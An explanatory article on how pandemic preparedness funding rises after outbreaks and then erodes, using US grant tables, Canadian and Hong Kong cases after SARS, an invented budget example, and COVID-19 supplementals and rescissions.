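# Boom-and-bust funding of pandemic preparedness, and budget designs meant to protect it

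## What preparedness money buys and how governments budget it

Pandemic preparedness is the work governments do before an outbreak so that they can detect a dangerous disease early and limit its harm. It includes disease surveillance, laboratories, trained staff, research on vaccines and drugs, stocks of medical supplies, and plans. Governments sharply increased spending on it after SARS, the H5N1 bird flu, Ebola in West Africa, and COVID-19. Much of the money from these surges disappeared in the quiet years that followed, when no major outbreak kept the threat in public view. This pattern is commonly called the cycle of panic and neglect.

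Legislatures and international bodies have tried to protect preparedness money through reserve funds, appropriations for future years, stockpiles, levies and pooled international funds. Judging these methods requires some knowledge of what the money buys and how budgets work, because most funding losses happen through ordinary budget procedure.

### The phrase "panic and neglect"

People complained about this cycle before the phrase for it was coined. In 2007, after Congress and the Bush administration had cut that year's pandemic funding, a writer for CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, warned in *A preparedness trifecta* that "preparedness fatigue" might have turned into lethargy. In March 2016, Keith Hansen of the World Bank described the full cycle without naming it, saying that pandemics attract attention at their height, then drop out of the headlines, "and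 we start all over again." A month later, Andrew Price-Smith and Jackson Porreca published "Fear, Apathy, and the Ebola Crisis" in a journal's *Ebola Special Issue* (2016). They called the pattern the fear-apathy cycle and attributed its repetition to cognitive biases, according to Duck of Minerva's *Revisiting the Fear-Apathy Cycle in Global Health in Light of COVID-19* (2020).

The common description of this pattern comes from Jim Yong Kim, then president of the World Bank. He told the Skoll World Forum, a yearly meeting of social entrepreneurs in Oxford, that "what happens every time" is a cycle of "panic, neglect, panic, neglect," according to Devex's *Pandemic response a cycle of 'panic and neglect,' says World Bank president*. Kim had recently seen support for the bank's new emergency facility shrink from fifteen donors, when he first talked about it, to only Japan and Germany.

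Weeks later, the phrase appeared in the title of *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (International Working Group on Financing Preparedness, 2017), which set out how countries might pay for preparedness. Peter Sands chaired the group, and the World Bank and the Wellcome Trust, a British health charity, supported it. The group credited the phrase to Kim's Oxford speech but misdated the speech to 2015. The Devex article mentions a plan that Kim announced in May 2016, so the speech must be from 2017. The group also repeated Hansen's description of the cycle almost word for word, perhaps because World Bank staff served as its secretariat. Kim used the phrase again in the World Bank (2017) press release on the report. He may not have coined the phrase, but the bank made it common.

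By October 2019, just before COVID-19, Brundtland and Sy (2019) could refer to the two-phase cycle without explaining it. *Epidemic Failure*, a German-language article, adds a phase of arrogance and denial, when the threat is first noticed, and a phase of analysis and self-criticism after the panic.

The editorial *Breaking the cycle of panic and neglect* (2025) describes the cycle as "ramping up efforts during outbreaks and then withdrawing resources once the immediate threat subsides". That definition is enough for tracking money, but the word "neglect" also implies a cause. Spending can fall after an outbreak simply because the legislature approved the emergency money as a one-time sum, even if nobody has forgotten about preparedness.

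### Preparedness and response

Response is what governments pay for once an outbreak has begun. *Financing the Pandemic Cycle* (Fan, Kim and colleagues, 2024) separates it from earlier work by an official trigger, usually a public health authority's declaration of an emergency. Prevention and preparedness come before the trigger. Prevention lowers the chance that a pathogen passes from an animal or a laboratory into people and spreads, and preparedness builds the ability to cope if it does. Response comes after the trigger and aims first to stop all transmission and, if that fails, to reduce illness and death. Recovery follows and overlaps with preparing for the next pandemic. The International Working Group used "preparedness" more loosely, to include prevention.

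The trigger for emergency funding is clear in law, but the line between response and preparedness is much less clear in the accounts. In 2014 and 2015 the World Bank committed a combined $1.6 billion (nominal) to Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone for ending the Ebola epidemic, recovery, stronger health systems and better preparedness for later outbreaks. The US Congress similarly included money for general public health capabilities, such as modern data systems, in its COVID-19 emergency laws. Preparedness is also hard to separate from routine health spending. A laboratory that would test samples in a pandemic tests ordinary patients the rest of the time, and how much of its budget counts as preparedness is partly a matter of judgment. The International Working Group on Financing Preparedness worried that funders would use the word "preparedness" to justify whatever they already wanted to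 buy.

Estimates of what preparedness costs vary widely. The working group thought that better preparedness might cost less than $1 per person per year in countries with a reasonably functioning health system. It also cited a US National Academy of Medicine commission's estimate of $4.5 billion a year for the whole world. Fan and colleagues give a figure on the order of $10 billion a year, compared with trillions of dollars in losses from COVID-19. These estimates are not adjusted for inflation since their publication, and no legislature had authorized or appropriated the sums. Because the definitions are so loose, comparing one named account over time is more useful than comparing two grand totals.

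### One-time and yearly costs

Almost every preparedness item on the list has a one-time cost and a yearly cost for the government.

| Item | Bought once | Paid for every year |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Reporting software, sequencing machines | Sample collection, analysts, software upkeep |
| Laboratories | Buildings, safety cabinets | Reagents, maintenance, quality checks |
| Trained staff | First training courses | Salaries, refresher courses, replacements for people who leave |
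| Vaccine and drug development | A particular trial, a production line | Research teams, keeping the line ready for use |
| Stockpiles | The first purchase | Storage, testing, replacement of expired stock |
| Plans | The first draft | Exercises and revision |

The running costs in the right-hand column are the difficult ones. A laboratory can't run tests without reagents, and a surveillance network produces nothing once its analysts have left. In his preface to the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness report, Sands wrote that preparedness is "not a one-off, but an ongoing requirement". Using the same split, the group recommended that aid donors pay for capital and other one-off items, such as laboratories and specialized training, and that the country itself take over the running costs wherever it can.

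A surge fits the middle column well. A large amount of money arrives quickly, with pressure to spend it, and equipment is easy to buy under those conditions. The running costs of that equipment then fall on the base budget, which is the regular yearly funding of an agency or programme, excluding emergency money.

### One programme in the United States budget

The American budget process has more steps than most, and a programme can fail to get its money at any of them. The example here is an invented programme called Sewage Watch, through which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, tests wastewater for new viruses. All its sums are also invented and are not adjusted for inflation.

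Congress begins with an authorization, a law that permits a programme and may name a sum. For Sewage Watch, it authorizes $100 million a year for five years. Newspapers report a $500 million programme, but Sewage Watch cannot spend anything yet because an authorization provides no money. Not every programme needs its own authorization. Sekar (2024) explains in *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* that the agency runs many activities under general and permanent powers, so yearly appropriations play a central role in setting its priorities.

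In the first year, the president requests $80 million for Sewage Watch, and Congress provides $60 million through an appropriation. This money is discretionary, so Congress has to vote on it again each year. A standing law provides mandatory appropriations without a new vote. With an advance appropriation, Congress approves money now that the agency can use only in later years.

CDC's budget mixes discretionary and mandatory funding. Sekar puts the enacted level for its core public health programmes in fiscal year 2024 at $9.248 billion (nominal), of which about $8 billion was discretionary and $1.186 billion came from a mandatory source, the Prevention and Public Health Fund. Some other mandatory programmes provide health services, and their cost depends on demand. One of these, the agency's programme of free vaccines for children, had estimated funding of $7.213 billion (nominal) in the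 same year. Sekar excludes it from the core figure so that it does not distort the trend.

An outbreak begins in Sewage Watch's second year. Congress passes a supplemental appropriation, which is money outside the regular yearly budget, usually a one-time sum for an emergency. Sewage Watch receives $300 million, which it can spend only on wastewater testing and only until the end of the fourth year. Its base budget stays at $60 million.

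In the third year the health secretary transfers $40 million of the $300 million to a refugee health programme. An agency may make such a transfer only where a law allows it, and the supplemental law contained a clause that did. Some transfers are routine. Under the evaluation tap, the health department redistributes up to 2.5 percent of certain appropriations among its own accounts, and in fiscal year 2024 CDC received $43 million this way (nominal). Appropriations acts specify who receives tap money but, as Sekar notes, not which accounts it comes from, so outsiders cannot trace the losses.

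In the fourth year, Congress wants to pay for flood relief without adding to the deficit. It looks for an offset, a cut in one place that pays for new spending elsewhere, and finds $70 million that Sewage Watch has not yet committed. Congress cancels this money by law, which is called a rescission. The two terms often appear together, but "offset" refers to the purpose of the cut, and a rescission is one legal way to make it.

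The last loss comes from money that expires before it is committed. Appropriations normally carry a deadline for signing contracts or awarding grants, although Congress can also provide money with no deadline. After the deadline, an agency may keep paying bills under existing contracts for five more years, but it may not start anything new. Sewage Watch still has $20 million uncommitted at the end of its fourth year, perhaps because state health departments could not hire fast enough, and it can no longer use that money. Of the original $300 million, $170 million has gone to testing wastewater.

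In the United Kingdom, which has a parliamentary system with multi-year plans, the Treasury agrees spending limits with each department for several years at a time, and Parliament then votes the money annually. A government with a majority seldom loses that vote, so a programme inside the plan is less likely than Sewage Watch to be cut by the legislature. The finance ministry is the greater risk, because the plan is a political commitment, not a standing law, and ministers can reopen it after an election or in a bad year. Departments also need the Treasury's consent for some transfers within their budgets, such as from capital projects to day-to-day costs. A health department that bought laboratories from its capital budget may therefore be unable to use the leftover money to staff them.

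### Ring-fencing and how to test it

Ring-fencing is any rule that reserves money for one purpose and makes it harder to use for another. Such a rule can act at four points, and a design that protects money well at one point may be weak at another.

Budget designs differ in where the money comes from. A levy is a tax or fee whose proceeds the law reserves for one purpose, and a trust fund is a government account that receives such earmarked revenue. Both give a programme an income that does not depend wholly on the yearly contest for general revenue. Designs also differ in how long the money lasts. Advance and mandatory appropriations can extend that period, and Congress tried this with Project BioShield, a fund for buying medical countermeasures. Rules can also restrict what the money may buy. For example, managers of a reserve fund set money aside in advance and may release it only when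 someone declares an emergency or events meet a trigger. Finally, designs differ in who can take the money away, through a transfer, a rescission or a change in the underlying law.

Sewage Watch's $300 million was only partly protected. It had a stated purpose and three years to run, but it came out of general revenue, the secretary could move part of it, and Congress could cancel whatever remained. No American statute can fully prevent cancellation, because any Congress can amend what an earlier one enacted. A statute can only make cancellation slower, more visible or more embarrassing.

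Two measurements show how well a ring-fence held. The retention rate is the share of the money originally promised to a purpose that reached that purpose:

retention rate = money that reached the purpose ÷ money originally promised

For the Sewage Watch supplemental, the rate is 170 ÷ 300, or about 57 percent. The rate depends heavily on which promise is used as the denominator. If the promise for the regular programme is the $500 million authorization, and Congress appropriated $60 million a year throughout, the rate cannot exceed 60 percent even without transfers or rescissions. With inflation at 3 percent a year, a flat $60 million buys in the fifth year what about $53 million bought in the first. According to Sekar, CDC's core funding stayed between roughly $6.5 billion and $8 billion from fiscal year 2011 to 2021, but those figures are nominal, so the seemingly stable funding lost some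 purchasing power.

Displacement, the other measurement, is harder to make. It occurs when protected money replaces ordinary funding instead of adding to it. Suppose that after the supplemental, Congress saw that Sewage Watch had plenty of cash and cut its annual base budget from $60 million to $45 million for the third, fourth and fifth years. The programme would have gained $170 million from the supplemental and lost $45 million through the yearly appropriations, for a net gain of $125 million, or about 42 percent of the headline figure.

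That calculation assumes that Congress would otherwise have kept the base budget at $60 million. Analysts can't observe what Congress would have done, so they have to infer it from the earlier trend, budget requests or similar programmes without protected money, and the inference is always open to dispute. The effect also occurs in other countries. The International Working Group on Financing Preparedness observed that outside aid prompts governments to shift their own budgets away from health. A protected fund can therefore deliver every promised dollar, for a perfect retention rate, and leave the country no better prepared than before.

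## Spending after SARS, H5N1 and Ebola

Two United States grant programmes provide a long, nearly continuous record of preparedness funding between outbreaks. Through the Public Health Emergency Preparedness agreement, CDC pays state, city and territorial health departments to prepare for all kinds of emergencies. The Hospital Preparedness Program, run by another part of the federal health department, helps hospitals and other health care providers plan together. Both programmes became large because of a bioterrorist attack, so the record starts in 2001, two years before SARS. Sums are nominal unless described as inflation-adjusted. Each US fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.

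### The anthrax letters, 2001

In the weeks after the 11 September attacks, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators, killing five people. CDC already had a small grant for bioterrorism preparedness, which began in 1999 at about $40 million, according to CDC's *PHEP Timeline*.

On 10 January 2002 President George W. Bush signed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism appropriation. About $1.1 billion of it was for better preparedness, disease surveillance and hospital capacity for a sudden rush of patients, according to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories in three countries. CDC's appropriation for state and local preparedness reached $940 million that fiscal year, more than twenty times the 1999 grant. The hospital programme received $135 million in its first year and $514 million in its second.

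Many of the country's roughly 2,000 public health laboratories used the money to upgrade equipment and computer networks, hire staff and arrange to work around the clock. Health departments also gained abilities they had lacked. CDC reports that all or nearly all of them can now mobilise staff for an emergency, plan with health care providers and hand out vaccines and drugs, according to *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations*. Most of these gains have yearly costs that a surge in funding seldom covers for long.

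Both grants had fallen below their peaks by fiscal year 2005. The table gives appropriations in millions of dollars. The adjusted columns convert them to 2019 dollars using the annual average US consumer price index.

| Fiscal year | State and local grant, nominal | State and local grant, adjusted | Hospital grant, nominal | Hospital grant, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 940 | 1,336 | 135 | 192 |
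| 2003 | 1,039 | 1,443 | 514 | 714 |
| 2004 | 918 | 1,243 | 515 | 697 |
| 2005 | 919 | 1,203 | 487 | 638 |
| 2006 | 823 | 1,044 | 474 | 601 |
| 2007 | 767 | 945 | 474 | 584 |
| 2008 | 746 | 886 | 423 | 503 |
| 2009 | 747 | 890 | 394 | 469 |
| 2010 | 761 | 892 | 426 | 499 |
| 2011 | 664 | 755 | 384 | 436 |
| 2012 | 657 | 732 | 380 | 423 |
| 2013 | 623 | 684 | 358 | 393 |
| 2014 | 656 | 708 | 255 | 275 |
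| 2015 | 661 | 713 | 255 | 275 |
| 2016 | 660 | 703 | 255 | 271 |
| 2017 | 660 | 688 | 255 | 265 |
| 2018 | 670 | 682 | 265 | 269 |
| 2019 | 675 | 675 | 265 | 265 |

The state and local figures up to 2009 come from CDC's *Public Health Preparedness*. Trust for America's Health's *Ready or Not* (2016) extends them and supplies the hospital figures to 2016. The group campaigns for higher public health budgets, but it took these numbers from government budget documents. The most recent state figures come from its *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Cooperative Agreement (CDC)* (2018) and from *The Impact of Chronic Underfunding on America's Public Health System* (Farberman, McKillop and colleagues, 2020). The hospital figures for 2018 and 2019 come from the federal health department's *Public Health and Social Services Emergency Fund Operating Plan for 2019*.

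The state and local column includes some minor related programmes until 2015 and covers only the agreement from 2016. The difference was about $8 million in 2016, and it probably explains why *A Funding Crisis for Public Health and Safety* (Lang, Warren and Kulman, 2018) gives $667 million for 2017 instead of $660 million. The table excludes one-time Ebola and Zika money.

In nominal terms, the state and local grant fell by 40 percent from 2003 to 2013. By 2019 it had recovered slightly, to 35 percent below its peak. Adjusted for inflation, it was worth about the same in 2019 as in 2013, and 53 percent less than in 2003. The hospital grant lost half its nominal value between 2004 and 2014. By 2019 it was worth 63 percent less than in 2003, after inflation.

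The 2003 figure includes a one-time $100 million supplement for smallpox preparedness. Without it, the peak is $939 million and the nominal fall to 2019 is 28 percent. The PolitiFact reporter Greenberg (2020) used that lower starting point and found that the two grants together had shrunk from over $2 billion to just under $1 billion between 2003 and 2020, after adjusting for inflation. Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Cooperative Agreement* (2020) gives a nominal fall of 26 percent since 2003, which is consistent with the same starting point and a later appropriation of $695 million.

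Congress gave CDC about $1.5 billion for terrorism preparedness and emergency response in both 2003 and 2009, even though the state grant shrank. Over that period, CDC's state and local line fell by $292 million, while its line for the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies, rose by $272 million. Health departments lost money for staff and laboratories while the federal government spent more on goods, a shift that CDC's total does not show.

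### SARS, 2003

SARS is a severe pneumonia caused by a coronavirus first identified in 2003. It spread from southern China to Hong Kong that February, and an infected traveller then took it to Toronto. It killed 299 people in Hong Kong and 44 in Canada. The United States had a few confirmed cases and no deaths, and SARS had no visible effect on the two American grants. Canada and Hong Kong reacted much more strongly.

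In Canada, an expert committee led by David Naylor called for a national public health agency, and the federal government founded the Public Health Agency of Canada in September 2004. The government's 2004 budget moved about C$404 million a year of existing money from the health ministry to the new agency and promised C$665 million in new money over three years.

Much of the new money was only loosely related to preparing for another outbreak like SARS. The budget set aside C$300 million for vaccination programmes, C$100 million for front-line public health services and C$100 million for computer systems to track disease. That left C$165 million, about a quarter of the total, for the agency itself and for emergency capacity. Ontario, the province that had suffered most from SARS, opened its own public health agency in 2008.

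Both agencies still existed in 2019, but parts of the system around them had weakened. In 2014 Parliament transferred management of the federal agency from the chief public health officer, a doctor, to a separate president. The agency's Global Public Health Intelligence Network, a 1990s system that scans world news for signs of outbreaks, stopped sending alerts to its international subscribers in 2019. Around the end of that year, the network's analysts included the Wuhan cases in a daily summary for officials but issued no alert. Ontario's April 2019 budget proposed merging 35 local health units into ten as part of a plan to save C$200 million a year.

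Hong Kong opened its Centre for Health Protection in June 2004, inside the existing Department of Health. The Hong Kong Jockey Club, which runs the city's legal betting and gives large sums to charity, pledged HK$500 million towards it. The government also put HK$450 million into a research fund for infectious diseases, and public hospitals built isolation wards. In 2011 the government folded the research fund into a broader one for health and medical research, where infectious disease projects had to compete with other fields for money.

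The centre lasted. On 31 December 2019, the day the authorities in Wuhan announced a cluster of pneumonia cases, Hong Kong stepped up surveillance at its borders. Hong Kong had been through a worse epidemic than Toronto, and repeated bird flu scares reminded its officials why the centre existed. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of those reminders from the effect of having an agency, but they show that an agency can survive a long quiet period while one of its functions declines. A loss like that of the Canadian alerts may not appear in any budget table.

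### H5N1 and H1N1, 2005 to 2013

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people, but by 2005 it had killed about half of those known to have caught it. It had spread through poultry in East Asia and reached Europe, and governments feared it would begin to pass easily between people. On 1 November 2005, President Bush requested $7.1 billion in emergency money. The largest item, $2.8 billion, was for making flu vaccine in cell cultures instead of chicken eggs, which would speed up production in a pandemic.

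Congress approved $3.8 billion for pandemic preparedness in December 2005 and another $2.3 billion in June 2006. The total of $6.1 billion was 86 percent of the request. In May 2006 the health department signed contracts worth more than $1 billion with five companies to develop cell-based vaccines. The department also bought antiviral drugs, masks and ventilators, and gave states money to write and practise pandemic plans.

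In 2006, flu supplements hid a cut in other preparedness grants to the states. An earlier CDC report, *Public Health Preparedness: Mobilizing State by State*, lists the preparedness grants awarded to each health department. Awards run somewhat below appropriations. They included flu supplements of $100 million in 2005, $225 million in 2006 and $175 million in 2007. With the supplements, total awards rose from $963 million in 2005 to $991 million in 2006, then fell to $897 million in 2007. Without them, awards fell from $863 million to $766 million and then to $722 million.

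The flu money seems to have displaced part of the ordinary grant. If Congress had kept the ordinary grant at its 2005 level for the next two years, health departments would have received about $237 million more, nearly half of the $500 million in flu money. The timing also fits, since Bush signed the first flu supplement and the smaller regular appropriation for 2006 on the same day. But the ordinary grant had already fallen after 2002, and Congress might have cut it without a flu scare. The flu money was also meant for specific tasks, so health departments could not simply use it to pay staff the ordinary grant no longer covered.

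The losses were uneven. West Virginia's award fell by 18 percent between 2002 and 2007, from $9.0 million to $7.4 million, even with the flu money included. New York City's rose by 26 percent, from $22.8 million to $28.8 million. During those years CDC added a programme to help large cities hand out drugs quickly after an attack, which probably explains part of the gap.

*Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations* reports that the state grant fell by 40 percent from a peak in 2006, but CDC's table of appropriations shows the peak in 2003. The grant peaked in 2006 only if the temporary flu supplements are counted.

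A flu pandemic came in 2009, but from a different virus, H1N1, which emerged in Mexico. Congress approved $7.65 billion that June, but $5.8 billion of it would become available only if the president told Congress it was needed. CDC gave health departments about $1.4 billion in one-time grants, nearly twice that year's regular state and local appropriation. The regular grant rose by only $14 million in 2010.

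H1N1 was milder than governments had feared, and the World Health Organization declared the pandemic over in August 2010. In fiscal year 2011, Congress cut the state and local grant by 13 percent and the hospital grant by 10 percent, so the pandemic had protected the base budget for about one year. The state grant reached its nominal low two years later. By 2019, the separate pandemic influenza account at the Department of Health and Human Services held $260 million in new money, according to the department, compared with the $6.1 billion that Congress had approved across the government in 2005 and 2006.

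### Ebola and Zika, 2014 to 2019

The West African Ebola epidemic came to international attention in March 2014 and killed more than 11,000 people. Doctors diagnosed four cases in the United States. The first patient, a traveller from Liberia, died in Dallas that October after infecting two nurses, and the episode raised doubts about whether ordinary hospitals could cope. Congress had just cut the hospital grant by 29 percent, from $358 million in fiscal year 2013 to $255 million in 2014, the steepest cut in the grant's history.

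President Barack Obama requested about $6.2 billion in emergency funding for Ebola in November 2014. Congress approved $5.4 billion in December, 42 days later. About half went to the health department, including roughly $1.8 billion for CDC, and most of the rest went to the State Department and the US foreign aid agency. About $600 million of CDC's share was for health security abroad and stayed available for five years, until September 2019. That was unusually long for emergency money, and it let CDC plan beyond the epidemic.

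In the United States, the health department worked with states to assess hospitals and designate the best prepared as Ebola treatment centres, because few hospitals could sustain that level of readiness. Greenberg reported that in a survey by the department's inspector general, about 70 percent of hospital administrators said their hospitals had been unprepared for a disease like Ebola in 2014. Only 14 percent said their hospitals were still unprepared three years later. The administrators were judging their own hospitals, and they warned that other demands on staff and money made the improvement hard to maintain. Abroad, CDC used its money to train disease investigators and strengthen laboratories and emergency operations centres.

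Part of the Ebola money soon went to fighting Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe birth defects and that spread through the Americas in 2015 and 2016. Obama requested about $1.9 billion for Zika in February 2016. In April, with Congress yet to approve any money, the administration redirected $589 million, including $510 million in unspent Ebola funds. Congress approved $1.1 billion 235 days after the request. The diversion alone reduced the retention rate of the $5.4 billion Ebola supplemental to at most about 91 percent, unless later money replaced the diverted funds. The loss was proportionally larger for the accounts that gave up the money, because much of the rest of the supplemental had already been spent.

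While CDC waited for Congress to fund the emergency response, it also took $44 million from states' preparedness grants, according to Farberman and colleagues. They add that restoring the money later does not undo the harm, because health departments cannot easily rehire the people they have let go.

After West Nile virus reached the United States in 1999, the government paid health departments to monitor and control mosquitoes. According to Trust for America's Health, that funding later shrank and many departments lost that capability. When Zika arrived, they had to rebuild much of it.

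In early 2018, with the five-year money for its foreign programme running out, CDC prepared to scale back its work in 39 of 49 partner countries from October 2019 and concentrate on the other ten. That May the Trump administration proposed rescinding $252 million in unspent Ebola money held for foreign aid. The proposal coincided with a new Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the administration withdrew it a few weeks later.

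CDC did not withdraw from partner countries on the scale it had planned. Farberman and colleagues record that Congress increased CDC's regular budget for fiscal year 2020, partly to replace the expiring global health security funds with annual ones. This was one of the few times in these years that a temporary surge led to a lasting increase in a base budget. The five-year term may have helped, because the public expiry date gave supporters several years to argue for a replacement. A new Ebola outbreak during those years probably helped too.

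### How far the money fell

Some episodes are easier to measure than others. Where a yearly series exists, the table gives the fall from the highest year to the lowest up to 2019.

| Episode and account | Sum voted, nominal | Peak year | Low year | Fall, nominal | Fall, inflation-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters: state and local grant | $2.9 billion for all purposes | 2003 ($1,039 million) | 2013 ($623 million) | 40% | 53% |
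| Anthrax letters: hospital grant | Part of the same $2.9 billion in the first year | 2004 ($515 million) | 2014 ($255 million) | 51% | 61% |
| SARS: Canada | C$665 million over three years | No separate series | No separate series | Unknown | Unknown |
| SARS: Hong Kong | HK$450 million for research | One-time sum | Merged into a wider fund in 2011 | Unknown | Unknown |
| H5N1: state and local grant with flu money | $6.1 billion for all purposes | 2006 ($991 million) | 2013 ($623 million) | 37% | 46% |
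| Ebola: CDC's five-year money for work abroad | $5.4 billion for all purposes, about $600 million for this | One-time sum | Expired in September 2019 | 100%, then partly replaced | Not applicable |

The H5N1 row slightly understates the fall, because its peak is the amount CDC awarded and its low is the amount Congress appropriated. The two rows for the state and local grant show the same account falling from different peaks, so they overlap and should not be added together.

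The Ebola row shows the largest fall, 100 percent, as expected for one-time money that reached its deadline. The loss in the two long-running grants is more serious. Congress renewed them every year but let them lose more than half of their purchasing power.

### Jobs in local health departments

Budget cuts affect preparedness mostly through the loss of staff. Local health departments lost more than 55,000 jobs between 2008 and 2017, according to a Trust for America's Health count reported in Bloomberg Law's *Decades of Yo-Yo Funding Hampering Covid-19 Response*. The National Association of County and City Health Officials, which surveys these departments, puts the loss at more than 51,000 since 2008. Both counts cover jobs across local public health, from restaurant inspections to vaccination clinics, but many of the people who do this work also respond to outbreaks.

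Neither count separates the effect of the recession from the effect of shrinking preparedness grants, but a rough calculation shows that the grant cuts explain few of the lost jobs. Between 2008 and 2017, the yearly value of the two grants fell by about $255 million. If all of that money had paid for local staff, at $80,000 a job including benefits, the cut would account for about 3,200 jobs, or 6 percent of the jobs lost. Adjusting the cut for inflation raises the share to about 10 percent. Both percentages are probably too high, since much of the money went to states, hospitals and equipment.

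Most of the job losses must therefore have had another cause, and the recession of 2008 and 2009 is the obvious one. John Auerbach, the president of Trust for America's Health, said that it led to dramatic cuts in state and local budgets and that the funding did not return when the economy recovered. The recession itself does not explain why so many of the jobs were still missing in 2017.

State health agencies were still shrinking just before COVID-19, even though the economy had long since recovered and was growing. Their workforce fell 7 percent between 2016 and 2019, from the equivalent of 98,877 full-time staff to 91,540, according to Farberman and colleagues.

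## Spending after COVID-19

COVID-19 led to a far larger surge in spending than SARS, bird flu or Ebola did. Congress later cancelled part of the money, and from 2025 the executive branch cancelled or held back more without a vote. All sums are unadjusted for inflation.

### Emergency money in 2020 and 2021

Congress passed six relief laws between March 2020 and March 2021, providing about $4.6 trillion, according to the Government Accountability Office's *COVID-19 Relief* (2023). The largest items were payments to households, business loans and unemployment benefits. Federal public health agencies, including CDC and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), received roughly $415 billion, about 9 percent of the total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Public Health Funding and the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023* (2023).

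Most of the $415 billion paid for response or economic relief. The five laws of 2020 supplied $305.6 billion of it. The table follows the breakdown in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Public Health Service* (2021). The last column is a rough classification, and the rows add up to slightly less than the total because of rounding.

| Purpose | Appropriated in 2020, billions | Kind of spending |
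|---|---|---|
| Paying hospitals and other providers for pandemic costs and lost revenue | $178.0 | Mostly economic relief |
| Vaccines, drugs, tests, supplies and extra hospital capacity | $53.4 | Mostly response |
| Testing, contact tracing and surveillance | $47.4 | Response, with some lasting laboratory capacity |
| Testing people without insurance | $1.0 | Response |
| Sums voted directly to agencies, including $15.3 billion for CDC | $25.6 | Mixed |

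The spending cannot be split more cleanly because Congress often gave agencies broad sums to "prevent, prepare for, and respond to coronavirus", and CDC passed much of its share to states as flexible grants. The Congressional Research Service therefore declined to give totals even for testing or vaccines.

The sixth law, the American Rescue Plan Act of March 2021, supplied the remaining $109 billion or so and contained most of the money that clearly counts as preparedness. Several of its provisions covered other diseases as well as COVID-19, according to the Congressional Research Service's *American Rescue Plan Act of 2021 (P.L. 117-2)* (2021). Congress provided $7.66 billion for public health workers, $1.75 billion for genetic sequencing of virus samples and $500 million for better data systems. *What's in the American Rescue Plan*, from the health policy research group KFF, lists another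 $6.05 billion for developing, making and buying vaccines, drugs and supplies.

Those four items add up to about 4 percent of the $415 billion, and preparedness was a small part of the surge by any reasonable count. The true share could be higher, because testing grants also equipped laboratories, or lower, because health departments used some of the workforce money for contact tracers they needed only briefly.

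Even a small part of the COVID-19 money, though, was far more than health departments usually received for preparedness. By December 2022, CDC had awarded $59.5 billion in COVID-19 grants to state, tribal and local agencies, though Sekar notes that this includes some regular funding. The total was 88 times the 2019 appropriation for the state and local preparedness grant. One CDC laboratory programme, which had distributed about $114 million for Ebola, handled two COVID-19 testing awards, of $10.25 billion and $19.11 billion, according to CDC's *Novel Coronavirus (COVID-19)*.

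### Proposals for longer-lasting money

The American Rescue Plan money was legally mandatory spending because Congress passed it through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget bills by a simple majority. Agencies could use the money over several years, but the law provided it only once.

In September 2021 the Biden administration published a $65.3 billion preparedness plan to run for seven to ten years, and asked Congress to put the first $15 billion into another reconciliation bill. The House passed a version with roughly $10 billion for public health and preparedness. In December Senator Joe Manchin, whose vote Democrats needed in an evenly divided Senate, rejected the bill. A smaller bill became law in August 2022 without the preparedness money.

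By then the administration had requested a larger sum in its fiscal year 2023 budget, $81.7 billion in mandatory preparedness money available for five years, including $28 billion for CDC. Congress adopted none of it. For fiscal 2024 the administration cut the request to $20 billion over five years, including $6.1 billion for CDC. Congress did not adopt that request or another for $20 billion the following year.

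Congress never voted separately on the $81.7 billion or the $20 billion, so its reasons for refusing them must partly be inferred. The fate of a smaller request for immediate needs offers a clue. In early 2022 the administration asked for $22.5 billion more to fight COVID-19, including $18.3 billion for the health department. Most of the department's share was for drugs, vaccines and tests, and some was for tracking new variants and researching next-generation vaccines. According to the Congressional Research Service (2022), congressional leaders put COVID-19 money into an early version of that year's spending bill and then took it out. Republicans had insisted on offsetting the new spending, and many House Democrats refused to do so with relief money already promised to their states. If Congress could not agree on how to pay for current vaccines, it was unlikely to find several times as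 much for a future outbreak.

Preparedness funding became harder to pass in January 2023, when Republicans took control of the House and Democrats could no longer use reconciliation. That June, Congress capped discretionary spending for two years. Mandatory funding would have been exempt from the caps, which appealed to supporters of preparedness but made people who wanted lower spending wary of it. Some members also argued that public health agencies should get no increase without reform, and that CDC should return to its "core" functions. In an analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service, some states and localities faced legal and institutional obstacles when they tried to hire staff with American Rescue Plan grants, which gave these members some evidence that money was not the only problem.

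The surge raised CDC's core funding by about 9 percent in fiscal 2022 and again in 2023, when it reached $9.269 billion. Congress added a general grant for public health infrastructure and $50 million for a new disease forecasting centre. Core funding then stopped growing and was about $9.1 billion in fiscal 2025, roughly 17 percent above 2021. Consumer prices rose by about 19 percent over the same four years, so core funding had not grown in real terms.

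### Rescissions in 2023 and 2024

Health agencies spent their pandemic money more slowly than the rest of the government. By the end of January 2023, the government as a whole had spent 90 percent of its relief funds. GAO put spending from the health department's emergency account at $277.5 billion out of $345.7 billion, or 80 percent. CDC's main pandemic account had spent $14.2 billion of its $26.4 billion, or 54 percent. Slow spending is reasonable for salaries and laboratory projects that run for years, but it leaves unspent balances visible to Congress when it looks for savings.

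Congress made the first large rescission in June 2023, as part of the deal that raised the federal borrowing limit. The House Budget Committee's *Largest Rescissions Package in History* estimates it at $27.7 billion from all accounts, of which about $13.5 billion came from the health department. That was 3 percent of what public health agencies had received in the pandemic, but Congress cancelled about half of the uncommitted money in the department's emergency account and just under half of CDC's.

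The negotiators left up to $7.3 billion for testing and contact tracing, $714 million for genetic sequencing, and money for next-generation vaccines. Other programmes, including those for public health workers, CDC's work abroad and the Medical Reserve Corps (a network of local volunteers), lost whatever money they had not yet committed. CDC had promised health departments a five-year grant to hire disease intervention specialists, who trace the contacts of infected people. It had not yet committed the money for the last two years, so the departments lost it.

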